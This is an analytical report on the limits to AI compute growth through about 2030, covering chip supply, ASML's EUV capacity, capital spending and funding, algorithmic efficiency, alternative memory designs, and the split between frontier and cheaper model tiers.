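An older figure from Epoch AI puts growth in the world's total stock of compute at 3.3-fold a year since 2022. This is consistent with the 2.5-fold growth in sales because it measures the total stock and includes the rush for chips in 2023. In the latest year on record, the stock grew 2.6-fold.

Sales growth may have slowed a little further since 2024, but Epoch AI finds that the change is not statistically significant and could be a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips, which had brought in no revenue by the end of July 2026. Shipments of Google's TPUs were already accelerating. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the second. Those third-quarter shipments provide more compute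 than OpenAI was using in total at the end of 2025.

Most of the estimates for individual chips could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. It counts chips when suppliers deliver them rather than when data centres switch them on. Growth rates are more reliable than totals if the errors stay similar from year to year.

### Growing by taking a larger share

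Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, but only 12 to 16 million were probably installed and running.

Suppose the two companies start with 20 percent and quadruple their compute each year while the world's stock triples. Their share grows by a third each year:

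share after *t* years = 20% × (4/3)^*t*

It doubles in 2.4 years and passes 80 percent within five. The result depends heavily on the growth of the world's stock, and 2.6-fold growth brings the limit much closer:

| Years from the end of 2025 | Share if the world's stock triples each year | Share if it grows 2.6-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 31% |
| 2 | 36% | 47% |
| 3 | 47% | 73% |
| 4 | 63% | over 100% |
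| 5 | 84% | – |

With 2.6-fold growth, the two companies would need every AI chip in the world by the autumn of 2029. They would have to slow down well before then, because other companies have reserved much of the supply under long contracts.

Google, Meta and SpaceXAI are also trying to grow quickly. All five frontier developers together used roughly 40 to 50 percent of the world's working compute at the end of 2025. If each quadrupled its compute every year while the world's stock grew 2.6-fold, the five would be using all of it by some point between mid-2027 and early 2028. That estimate may be too early, because nobody outside Google and Meta knows how fast their frontier labs are growing. Deals between the five don't postpone the limit. When Anthropic rented Colossus 1 from SpaceXAI, Anthropic's share rose but the group's share stayed the same.

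OpenAI doesn't expect growth in its computing power to slow much before the end of 2027. It forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts of data-centre capacity that year. If that means 12 gigawatts, its capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year from the end of 2025. Its computing power would grow about 3.5-fold a year, because newer chips do more computation per watt.

### The bill for quadrupling

Once developers can't increase their share of the world's new compute, quadrupling their own compute each year requires quadrupling global output. Better chips would cover part of that increase. If each dollar buys 49 percent more performance every year, capital spending has to rise by a factor of 4 ÷ 1.49, or about 2.7, each year. Epoch AI takes $1 trillion as a plausible starting point for that spending in 2027.

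| | AI capex needed for 4× growth in new compute | AI capex needed for 2.5× growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 2028 | $2.7 trillion | $1.7 trillion |
| 2029 | $7.2 trillion | $2.8 trillion |
| 2030 | $19 trillion | $4.7 trillion |

A trillion dollars is almost 1 percent of the world's annual output. If the world economy grew at an ordinary 3 percent a year, it would add roughly $6 trillion over the two years to 2029. If AI capex grew 2.7-fold a year, its increase over the same period would take up all of that. Epoch AI concludes that AI capex can grow this fast only if AI starts to speed up the economy dramatically.

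The 2.5-fold column roughly matches the industry's current growth rate. The largest cloud companies have been raising capex by about 70 percent a year, and 1.7 × 1.49 is 2.5. Even this growth is getting harder to pay for. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that the combined capex of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Once it does, they have to borrow, draw down savings or find outside investors.

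The 49 percent figure is uncertain. Epoch AI gives a range of 36 to 66 percent, which would put the 2029 bill between $5.8 trillion and $8.7 trillion. The data also stop at the end of 2025, before the steepest rises in memory prices, and cover only the chips themselves. If more expensive memory cut one year's improvement to 15 percent, the 2029 bill would be about $9.3 trillion.

The consultancy McKinsey projects that demand for data centres could reach 156 gigawatts by 2030. The Information, using an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive of up to $50 billion per gigawatt, puts the total cost at close to $7 trillion. For computing power to keep quadrupling, that much would have to be spent in 2029 alone.

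### How many chips can ASML's machines print?

Even with enough money, companies could not buy that much compute by 2029 if chip factories lacked the machines to make it. Dylan Patel expects the supply of ASML's EUV machines to be the main limit by 2028 or 2029. These machines use light to print a pattern from a mask onto a wafer, and an advanced wafer needs many such exposures.

Patel starts with a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips, which takes about 55,000 3-nanometre wafers, 6,000 5-nanometre wafers and 170,000 wafers of DRAM. The rest is arithmetic:

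- At 20 EUV passes each, the 3-nanometre wafers need 1.1 million passes. The other wafers bring the total to about 2 million.
- A machine that exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 percent of the time makes 75 × 0.9 × 8,760, or about 590,000 passes a year.
- A gigawatt a year therefore occupies about 3.4 machines, which Patel rounds up to 3.5.
- Chipmakers already have 250 to 300 machines. If ASML ships 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and gradually more until it reaches 100 in 2030, the world will have about 700.
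- If they all made AI chips, 700 machines would support 200 gigawatts of new compute a year.

A rule of thumb that ASML published in 2018 supports the speed of 75 wafers an hour, though this is well below the 220 or so that ASML advertises. According to Live in the Future, a technology site, ASML estimated that one machine could process one layer on about 45,000 wafers a month, close to the 49,000 implied by Patel's figures. The site suggests 55,000 to 60,000 for today's faster machines, which would raise Patel's ceiling to between 230 and 250 gigawatts. It also estimates that TSMC's main 3-nanometre process uses about 19 EUV layers and its 2-nanometre process 20 to 22, close to Patel's 20.

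Patel's count includes the 100 machines that ASML would ship in 2030, but these would add little computing power that year. ASML assembles each machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer and rebuilds it there, which takes many months. Without those 100 machines, the ceiling falls to about 170 gigawatts.

ASML's shipments also differ from Patel's forecast. Live in the Future, citing Reuters, reports that ASML shipped 48 EUV machines in 2025 and has a target of 60 for 2026, fewer than Patel assumed. But *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that ASML planned to add 30 percent to its capacity in 2027 and possibly another 30 percent in 2028. If these increases apply to EUV machines, ASML would reach about 100 a year in 2028, two years earlier than Patel expected. The lower start and faster growth almost cancel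 out, for a total of 590 to 640 machines at the end of 2029.

In October ASML said that even this expansion would not fully meet demand in 2027 and 2028, and that it was looking for ways to add more. Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026) reported that some customers already wanted to order for 2029 and 2030. The supply chain is the slowest part to expand. Patel says the machines need specialised mirrors from the German company Zeiss and a light source that hits droplets of molten tin with lasers, and that the supply chain includes more than ten thousand suppliers in all.

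Chipmakers may not buy all the machines ASML plans to build. ASML once wanted to be able to make 90 EUV machines a year by 2025, according to SemiAnalysis' *ASML & The Semiconductor Market In 2025 & 2030*, but it shipped a little over half that number. Bits&Chips, a Dutch trade publication, suggests that chipmakers' caution may still limit production more than ASML does.

Faster EUV machines could eventually raise the limit on chip production by half. ASML has demonstrated a 1,000-watt light source that would increase its machines' advertised speed from 220 to 330 wafers an hour, Wccftech reports. But ASML expects to reach that speed only around 2030, according to *ASML’s 1,000W EUV claim could lift wafers/hour by ~50%*.

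### Will every machine serve AI?

Patel admits that AI won't get every EUV machine, because phones, PCs and ordinary servers need advanced chips too. The energy data company Enverus estimates that AI used 20 to 25 percent of the world's EUV passes in 2025 and will use about 30 percent in 2030, according to EnergyNow (2026). On Patel's other assumptions, 30 percent would support 60 gigawatts a year. Sam Altman wants OpenAI alone to add a gigawatt a week by then, which would take 52 of those 60 gigawatts.

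Enverus's own forecast is lower still, at 25 gigawatts of AI chips in 2030, with a range of 18 to 35. This may include only the chips' power. A data centre needs about twice as much power as its AI chips, so the forecast could be equivalent to roughly 50 gigawatts by Patel's measure.

A 30 percent share for AI is probably too low. AI was due to take 86 percent of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers in 2027, and its memory also needs EUV machines. But the share cannot reach 100 percent as long as people keep buying phones and computers.

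To see what each share would mean for growth, take the 20 gigawatts of new American capacity that SemiAnalysis expected for 2026 as a starting point, and assume that each watt supports 40 percent more computing every year:

| AI's share of EUV passes in 2030 | New compute in 2030 | Average growth in new compute, 2026–2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60 gigawatts | 1.8× a year |
| 50% | 100 gigawatts | 2.1× a year |
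| 100% | 200 gigawatts | 2.5× a year |

Counting new capacity outside the United States would raise the starting point and lower these growth rates. To maintain today's 2.5-fold growth, AI would need nearly every EUV machine in the world by 2030. Fourfold growth would take more than 1,300 gigawatts a year, over six times Patel's ceiling, so it would be out of reach even if the true ceiling were twice as high.

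### Longer waits between investments

In a 2025 analysis, Epoch AI predicted a slowdown for a different reason. Investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold increase in compute all at once, because they don't know whether it will earn its money back. They would rather pay for perhaps a tenfold increase, see how much the resulting models earn, and then decide on the next. But each increase takes longer to build than the one before:

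| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | about 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

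On average, each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the wait. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, a developer would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Epoch AI moved that date to about 2035 to account for the longer waits. It acknowledged that each tenfold increase might add as little as four months.

So far the leading developers have sped up. OpenAI planned to spend about three times as much on compute in 2026 as in 2025, and Anthropic's spending has been growing fourfold a year. The largest sites have also grown faster. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers had doubled every nine months since 2019. Since August 2024, the record performance has doubled every seven months.

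Lenders have also funded new data centres sooner than the model assumed, without waiting to see what the previous round would earn. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind it, much of which investors arranged before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply in 2026.

Investors still wanted protection, so Broadcom and Google, which benefit when Anthropic uses more TPUs, agreed to cover part of the losses if the payments stopped. Investors lent $4.5 billion without Broadcom's support, but at 8.5 percent interest, compared with 5.75 percent on the largest supported loan. The money for chips also arrives in about 16 stages as the hardware is delivered. Investors are still committing money step by step, but the steps now overlap, which weakens the mechanism behind Epoch AI's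 forecast.

Plans for the largest data centres show one sign of slower growth. If the seven-month doubling continued, the biggest site would reach about 5 million H100-equivalents in January 2028. The largest that Epoch AI expects by then, Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana, would have 3.7 million. Such sites usually take about two years to build, so a larger rival would probably have to be under construction already. Epoch AI could have missed one, though, and some construction is much faster. SpaceXAI built the first part of Colossus 1 in 122 days.

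### Nesov's forecast of a slowdown after 2028

Vladimir Nesov made a similar prediction in *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), based on the cost of the largest training systems. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. The Abilene site was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026, with roughly 160 times the computing power, which means growth of about 3.55-fold a year. Getting more computing power per dollar accounts for 1.4-fold, and higher spending accounts for the rest.

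Nesov estimates that Abilene cost $22 billion to $28 billion. If costs kept rising 2.35-fold a year, a comparable system would cost about $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. He considers the 2028 figure just plausible, but the 2030 figure implausible unless AI has become far more capable. Once spending levels off, only the 1.4-fold yearly improvement remains. Training compute would grow 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

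Commenters on the essay expected a milder slowdown. One estimated later growth at about 1.56-fold a year, from 1.3-fold growth in chip production and 1.2-fold improvement in hardware. Another pointed out that chip designers could cut their profit margins if demand weakened, making data centres 30 to 60 percent cheaper. Nesov replied that such a cut can happen only once, so even the largest would save less than three of the 22 years.

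Nesov's forecast for 2026 has held up well. Abilene was on course for about a million H100-equivalents in November, as he expected, and Colossus 2 already has 1.5 million. Costs are also in line with his forecast. In its case that compute growth can't last, Epoch AI gives much the same reason as Nesov, that spending can't keep multiplying unless the economy is transformed.

Training runs have grown more slowly than the computing power available for them. Nesov expected systems of 2026 to be able to train models with about 4 × 10²⁷ calculations, over four times the figure for GPT-6 Astra, the largest run on record. Developers got clusters of that size only this year, so it is too early to tell whether training runs will fall short of that figure. But Astra used about 47 times as much compute as Nesov estimates for GPT-4. Over roughly four years, that is growth of less than threefold a year,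 well below the fivefold trend for frontier models since 2020. Developers may have chosen to use their extra compute for experiments and inference, so the slower growth doesn't show that they were short of chips.

### How long can a training run last?

Developers have also increased training compute by running their chips for longer, but they will soon have little to gain from extending runs further. Epoch AI found that training runs had lengthened by 40 percent a year since 2020. It expects them to reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027, though this could happen anytime between 2025 and 2029.

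The limit exists because a developer that starts later can use better chips and better methods. Suppose a model has to be finished by a certain date, and the developer is stuck with whatever chips and methods it had at the start. The useful compute from a run of length *L* is then proportional to

*L* × e^(−*gL*)

where *g* is the rate at which chips and methods improve together. The best length is 1/*g*. Epoch AI assumes that methods improve threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold, so *g* is ln(3 × 1.35), or 1.4, and the best length is 0.71 years, about 8.6 months.

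If training runs stopped getting longer, growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold unless developers added chips faster, either by building larger clusters or by spreading a run across several sites. Slower progress would also relax the limit on run length somewhat. If methods improved only twofold a year, the best length for a run would be about 12 months.

### What could keep growth going?

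Developers can keep training compute growing for a while by taking compute from their other work. Final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research spending in 2024, and research took about half of its compute in 2025, so final runs may use only around 5 percent of the total. If OpenAI raised that to 50 percent, it could train with ten times as much compute on the same chips. Even if its total compute grew only 1.5-fold a year, training compute could keep growing fivefold a year for about two years. Epoch AI likewise expected in 2025 that this would work for one to two years. It would leave less compute for experiments and paying customers, which would make the next round of growth harder.

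The world's stock of compute would keep growing even if spending stopped rising. Suppose sales of new compute grow 2.5-fold a year through 2027, and capex then stays flat while chips keep improving by 49 percent a year. If nobody retired old chips, the stock would still grow 1.9-fold in 2028, 1.7-fold in 2029 and 1.6-fold in 2030. Over those three years it would grow fivefold, compared with about sixteenfold if sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year. One of Nesov's commenters guessed that if compute growth slowed greatly by 2029, model progress would not be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032, because developers would still be learning to use the compute they had.

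AI revenue could also pay for faster construction. By May 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $47 billion, roughly five times its level at the start of the year, according to Epoch AI. In response, Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone intend to expand their first financing deal for Anthropic, worth $35 billion, into more than 20 gigawatts of projects for frontier developers through 2028.

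Revenue would have to grow enormously to support continued quadrupling. Recovering $7.2 trillion over five years takes about $1.4 trillion a year, before interest, electricity or staff. Anthropic's sales in the third quarter of 2026 ran at an annual rate of about $67 billion. If they kept growing at that quarter's rate of 45 percent, they would reach $1.4 trillion a year in a little over two years. Few forecasters would extend that trend so far, but it shows why cost alone doesn't rule out continued quadrupling. The supply of ASML's machines is a firmer limit before 2030, because ASML and its suppliers would need years to expand even if AI companies offered to pay for everything.

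## Can better methods and different chips make up for scarce hardware?

Better methods can probably make up for much, but not all, of a slowdown in hardware. Different chips are likely to help less, because most still need memory or advanced wafers, and both are scarce.

### Getting more out of each chip

A model's parameters are the numbers it learns in training. Many large models use a design called mixture of experts, which divides most of the parameters into groups and uses only a few groups for each token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters that uses 49 billion of them, about 3 percent, for each token. This reduces calculation and memory traffic, but all 1.6 trillion parameters have to stay loaded in memory because the next token may need different groups.

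Storing the parameters less precisely saves space. At 8 bits each, 1.6 trillion parameters take up 1,600 gigabytes and would need six of Nvidia's B300 chips, compared with three at 4 bits. DeepSeek uses 4 bits for the expert groups. This doesn't speed up the calculations yet, because current chips multiply a 4-bit number by an 8-bit one no faster than they multiply two 8-bit numbers. DeepSeek estimates that future chips could do this mixed multiplication a third more efficiently.

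The model also needs memory for context. As it works through a text, it stores intermediate results for earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them. This store, the KV cache, normally grows with the text, so it takes up a lot of memory when an agent works on one task for hours. With a million tokens of context, DeepSeek's large V4 model needs a tenth as much cache as its predecessor, V3.2, and 27 percent as much computation per token.

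DeepSeek's next model shrank the cache again. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), several layers share one copy of the context, stored as 4-bit numbers, and the main cache takes 890 bytes per token. A million tokens therefore need about 0.9 gigabytes, while DeepSeek's first model would have needed roughly 390, more than a B300 holds. These savings matter most for long tasks, because in a short chat the parameters use far more memory than the context.

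Developers can also keep their chips busier. Well-run jobs use about 35 to 50 percent of a chip's rated calculating speed, and Meta reported 38 to 43 percent when it trained its largest Llama 3.1 model. Going from 40 to 50 percent would add as much compute as buying a quarter more chips. But these gains are limited, because no chip can exceed 100 percent of its rated speed.

### How fast does the compute needed for training fall?

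Better algorithms and data let developers train an equally capable model with less compute each year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of a 10-fold reduction each year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) also lists older estimates of 3-fold and 3.5-fold.

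The nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gives a much higher figure in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. The paper tracks the least training compute that any model has needed to reach a given score, which is the compute needed to catch up. That amount can fall faster than the compute needed to advance the frontier, since followers can, for example, train on a stronger model's outputs.

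The estimates vary so much because developers rarely disclose training compute and benchmarks don't stay useful for long. Researchers often have to fit a trend to only a few models, and Epoch AI found that this method sometimes gives absurd results, such as a 30,000-fold improvement in a year. There is also too little public data on the training that turns a base model into a reasoning model.

Even so, these estimates show roughly how much better methods could compensate for slower growth in hardware. Researchers multiply training compute by the gain from better methods to get "effective compute". Suppose capability rises by the same amount each time effective compute doubles, and growth in training compute falls from fivefold to twofold a year:

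| Yearly gain from methods | Growth in effective compute before | Growth after | Share of the old pace that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 10× | 4× | 60% |
| 3× | 15× | 6× | 66% |
| 10× | 50× | 20× | 77% |
| 50× | 250× | 100× | 83% |

This assumes that methods keep improving at the same rate with less compute for experiments. But in a model by Whitfill and his co-authors, progress in methods slows in proportion to compute growth. If all compute growth slowed from fivefold to twofold, 43 percent of the old pace would remain.

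### Why savings have not reduced demand

If a new method cuts the compute for each task to a quarter, total demand for compute falls only if customers run fewer than four times as many tasks. So far, cheaper and better models have increased use enough to keep chips running at capacity.

In March 2026, Patel compared GPT-4 with GPT-5.4, then the current model. GPT-5.4 is far more capable and cheaper to run, so an H100 can generate more tokens with it. He guesses that the market for GPT-4's output was worth at most tens of billions of dollars, while GPT-5.4's is probably worth more than $100 billion. An H100 could therefore bring in more revenue than three years earlier, which helps explain why H100 rents rose in early 2026 even though faster chips were on sale.

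Developers also use efficiency savings to offer more. DeepSeek used V4's smaller cache to make million-token contexts routine. If customers then give the model ten times as much text, the tenfold saving in cache disappears. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* notes that the cost of reaching a given capability falls rapidly, but many customers move to more capable models instead of keeping the saving.

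### Could ordinary memory replace HBM?

Ordinary DRAM takes up far less wafer area than HBM, so chips that used it would ease the shortage. The trouble is speed. Memory connects to a chip along its edges, and there is only so much edge. A stack of HBM4 takes up about 11 to 13 millimetres of it and has 2,048 connections, each carrying about 10 billion bits a second. Dividing by eight gives bytes:

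2,048 × 10 billion ÷ 8 ≈ 2.5 terabytes a second

Patel estimates that DDR5 would have 64 to 128 connections in the same space as HBM4, each carrying about 8 billion bits a second, for a total of 64 to 128 gigabytes a second. HBM4 is therefore 20 to 40 times as fast.

A model with 16 billion active parameters at 4 bits each has to read 8 gigabytes from memory for each token. It could generate at most about 320 tokens a second for a single user with one HBM4 stack, but only 8 to 16 with DDR5 in the same space.

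A chip can get more total output from slow memory by reading the parameters once and using them to generate the next token for many users. But it has to read each user's context separately, so larger groups take longer to serve. Much of the chip's computing power would sit idle while it waited for data.

Slower memory would do for overnight work, such as sorting documents, but such work may not create much demand for a different chip. Patel thinks Anthropic could already cut the price of one of its models to a quarter or a fifth by running it at about half the speed on HBM chips, but doesn't because customers don't want a slow model. SemiAnalysis' *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* reports that many of the firm's engineers pay six times the price for 2.5 times the speed. Well-paid engineers are unusual customers, though, and companies with large, routine jobs might be more willing to wait overnight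 for a lower price.

Ordinary memory is more promising for data that a model doesn't need for every token. When a user pauses a long task, the system can move part of the stored context to the server's own memory or a solid-state drive and fetch it later. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash does this and needs about an eighth as much storage for it as V4-Flash. Reading a prompt also needs less memory bandwidth than writing an answer, because the chip processes many tokens each time it reads the parameters. In 2025, Nvidia announced Rubin CPX, a platform that uses different chips for the two jobs.

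### Chips that keep data on the die

Cerebras and Groq avoid HBM by building memory, called SRAM, into the logic chip. Groq's chip can move 150 terabytes a second, about 60 times as much as a stack of HBM4. But SRAM takes up far more silicon per bit than DRAM. Cerebras's WSE-3, a single chip that covers most of a wafer, holds 44 gigabytes. At 4 bits each, V4.1-Flash's 552 billion main parameters would take up 276 gigabytes, which would just fit on one B300 but would need seven WSE-3s. The seven WSE-3s would generate text much faster and serve many more users than one B300, so the difference in cost is smaller than the difference in capacity.

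These designs therefore use more logic wafers but less HBM and advanced packaging. That trade was attractive in 2025, when advanced logic was easier to get, but is less so now that TSMC's 3-nanometre lines are full. However, these chips lose little memory if they are made on older lines, because SRAM hardly shrank between the 5- and 3-nanometre processes.

On-chip memory is a poor replacement for HBM in training the largest models, because training stores several extra numbers for each parameter. It also has too little room to serve many users with long contexts at once. Even with DeepSeek's compressed cache, a WSE-3 that held nothing else would have room for only about 49 contexts of a million tokens, and it would not have room for even one with the cache of DeepSeek's first model. Better compression could therefore make chips like the WSE-3 useful for more kinds of work.

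SRAM-based chips are likely to work alongside HBM chips, handling tasks for which customers will pay for speed. Nvidia paid $20 billion to license Groq's technology, and according to news reports in May 2026, Anthropic was discussing buying SRAM-based chips from Fractile.

AI may also make specialised chips quicker to design. Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, said adapting the company's library of basic circuits to a new manufacturing process once took eight people about ten months, and that an AI tool now does it overnight. Chipmakers would still need factory capacity to produce the new designs.

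### Can AI researchers replace experiments?

Developers find better methods by combining research labour with compute for experiments. If AI does more of the labour, progress on a fixed supply of chips depends on how well labour can substitute for compute. Economists often write this as

F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

where F is total research effort, K is research compute, L is labour and γ sets how much weight compute gets. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. If compute stays fixed and the two have equal weight today, more labour raises research effort by these amounts:

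| | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 (hard to substitute) | 1.8× | 2.0× |
| σ = 1 | 3.2× | 10× |
| σ = 2 (easy to substitute) | 4.3× | 30× |

With σ at 0.5, even unlimited labour could only double research effort. The limit depends on the starting point, and a company with plenty of chips but very few researchers could gain far more. Tadepalli's formula for Anthropic's speed-up used the middle case, σ = 1.

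*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between compute and staff from 2014 to 2024. σ measures how easily labour can replace compute. The paper compares the ratio of compute to staff with the ratio of wages to the price of compute. If companies buy much more compute per employee as compute gets cheaper relative to wages, σ is high. The estimate is 2.58, which means AI labour could replace a great deal of compute.

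They then assumed instead that researchers need experiments close to the size of a frontier model, so the experiments get bigger as the models do. This lowered the estimate to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

The two results disagree because one uses the price of a single calculation and the other uses the price of a frontier-sized experiment. The first fell sharply relative to wages, while the second rose because models grew so quickly. Companies meanwhile spent a growing share of their budgets on compute. If compute was getting cheaper, that growing share suggests that it can replace labour, but if compute was getting more expensive, it suggests that researchers can't do without it.

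The data can't settle which assumption is right. There were only 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute. This holds the number of frontier-sized experiments constant, which they acknowledge could badly distort the second result. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, or at least ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice as much of each.

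Cunningham and colleagues also roughly estimated whether AI could keep speeding up its own progress without more compute or human researchers. For that to happen, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. They put the actual gain at about 9 percent since coding agents appeared, though it seemed to be rising. Some models leave out the experimental bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, covers only whether AI can replace human researchers.

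### Choosing better experiments

AI can also save compute by choosing experiments more carefully. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this in October with eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. The AI under test designed each experiment and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, always wrote and ran the code so that differences in coding skill did not affect the comparison. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single H100.

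The researchers gave 24 human experts, at least two per task, the same coding agent and limits, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard. If an AI needs 20 hours of computing to reach a score that took the expert 40, for example, it is twice as efficient with compute. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37.

If the result held inside a frontier developer, replacing expert-designed experiments with ones designed by the AI would make up for a 57 percent cut in research compute. A developer that kept all its compute would progress about 45 percent faster, according to Tadepalli's formula. But developers already use AI in their research, so recent progress probably includes some of this gain.

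Frontier research is also harder than these tasks. It uses many chips at once, and researchers rarely have a quick, reliable score to guide them. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the two models they tested became roughly half as efficient, though the drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks. The AI models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a small improvement was real or due to chance.

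None of the 540 AI submissions that the researchers classified contained a new invention. Most adjusted or combined known methods, but so did most of the human experts' submissions.

The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores, regardless of compute, have doubled every 14.6 months. AI is therefore improving much faster at reaching good results quickly than at producing outstanding ones.

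AI systems that do research also need chips to run on. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. Its experiments used 40 hours on the H100, which at $2.50 an hour account for only $100 of the $282, so most of the money went to running the AI. Better experiments also don't reduce the compute needed to serve customers until they lead to more efficient models.

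### Which gains favour large developers?

A smaller cache and lower precision help almost anyone who runs a model, and DeepSeek has published both its methods and its models. Mixture of experts is less useful to someone with a single chip, which may not have enough memory for all the parameters. But models can also be made smaller. In DeepSeek's tests, the base version of V4.1-Flash roughly matched the base version of the largest V4 model in knowledge, reasoning and coding, with a third of the parameters.

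Anyone can pay for an AI to plan experiments, but the same percentage saving frees up more computing for a developer with more chips. Frontier developers can also use their strongest models before releasing them.

Some improvements in training methods help large developers much more than small ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce an estimated 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. On small models, they could account for less than a hundredfold gain. Most of the rest came from changes that help more as training runs get larger. The most important was the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. An older design needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

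Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes an extreme hypothetical case in which an algorithm doubles efficiency in a tiny training run but improves it a thousandfold in a run ten billion times larger. A small developer could know about such an algorithm and still get little from it.

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of the apparent progress in methods came from using a few good ideas in ever larger training runs. Slower growth in compute would then also slow the efficiency gains that might otherwise make up for it. But the researchers extrapolated from experiments at most about a hundred-thousandth the size of the training runs they wanted to explain, and they didn't test the effects of better data.

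## Is the industry dividing into an expensive frontier and a cheaper second tier?

AI models are splitting into expensive and cheaper tiers, but the cheaper models are not clearly falling further behind. Frontier developers charge more for their best models, while ordinary capabilities keep getting cheaper. The best open-weight models match frontier models within a few months on most public tests, though they lag further on long or unfamiliar tasks. Scarce hardware probably widens the split but didn't create it.

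### Why old chips are cheap to run

Matsuoka makes the fullest case for a lasting division between a luxury tier and a mass tier. He starts with the cost of running models. Because memory speed limits how fast a chip generates text, he measures this cost in dollars per petabyte (a million gigabytes) of data read:

cost per petabyte = (purchase + electricity + operations, per hour) ÷ petabytes read per hour

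For the purchase cost, he adds 50% to the chip's price to cover the server, network and building, then spreads the total over four years. An owner that has already paid for its chips can ignore this cost when deciding the lowest price it will accept.

| | New Nvidia GB300, 2026 | H100 already paid for |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase, per hour | $2.35 | – |
| Electricity, per hour | $0.15 | $0.07 |
| Operations, per hour | $0.25 | $0.25 |
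| Petabytes read per hour | 15.8 | 6.0 |
| Cost per petabyte | $0.174 | $0.054 |

A company that has just bought GB300s has costs 3.2 times as high as those of a company that owns old H100s. The H100 owner could charge 10 cents per petabyte and make a profit, while the GB300 buyer would lose money at that price.

Matsuoka expects the gap to narrow to 1.9-fold in 2027, when Nvidia's Rubin chips double memory speed, then widen by 2029 to about threefold if memory prices return to normal and more than fourfold if they don't. By then the owners of today's B200 chips will have paid for them and can run them for 2.2 cents per petabyte. Companies that already own chips therefore keep their cost advantage over first-time buyers, even as one generation of old chips replaces another.

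The calculation is sound, but cheap memory explains only part of the lead. Patel puts the full cost of an H100 at $1.40 an hour, or about 23 cents per petabyte on Matsuoka's assumptions. H100s were therefore a worse purchase than GB300s are now, and they are cheap only because their owners no longer count the purchase price. If a GB300 cost $40,000 instead of the $55,000 Matsuoka assumes, the gap would still be 2.5-fold.

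The lead also matters little while chips are scarce. In April 2026 H100s rented for $2.10 to $2.70 an hour, or 35 to 45 cents per petabyte, and at that price a newcomer with GB300s would make money too. Old chips threaten newcomers only if demand weakens and prices fall towards running costs.

The age of a chip also affects which models it can run. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, needs about 750 gigabytes of memory at 8 bits per parameter, which takes ten older H100s but only three newer GB300s. Matsuoka thinks old chips are best suited to models that need up to 100 or 200 gigabytes, including many compressed open-weight ones. If so, the mass tier would run mostly on old hardware and the luxury tier mostly on new.

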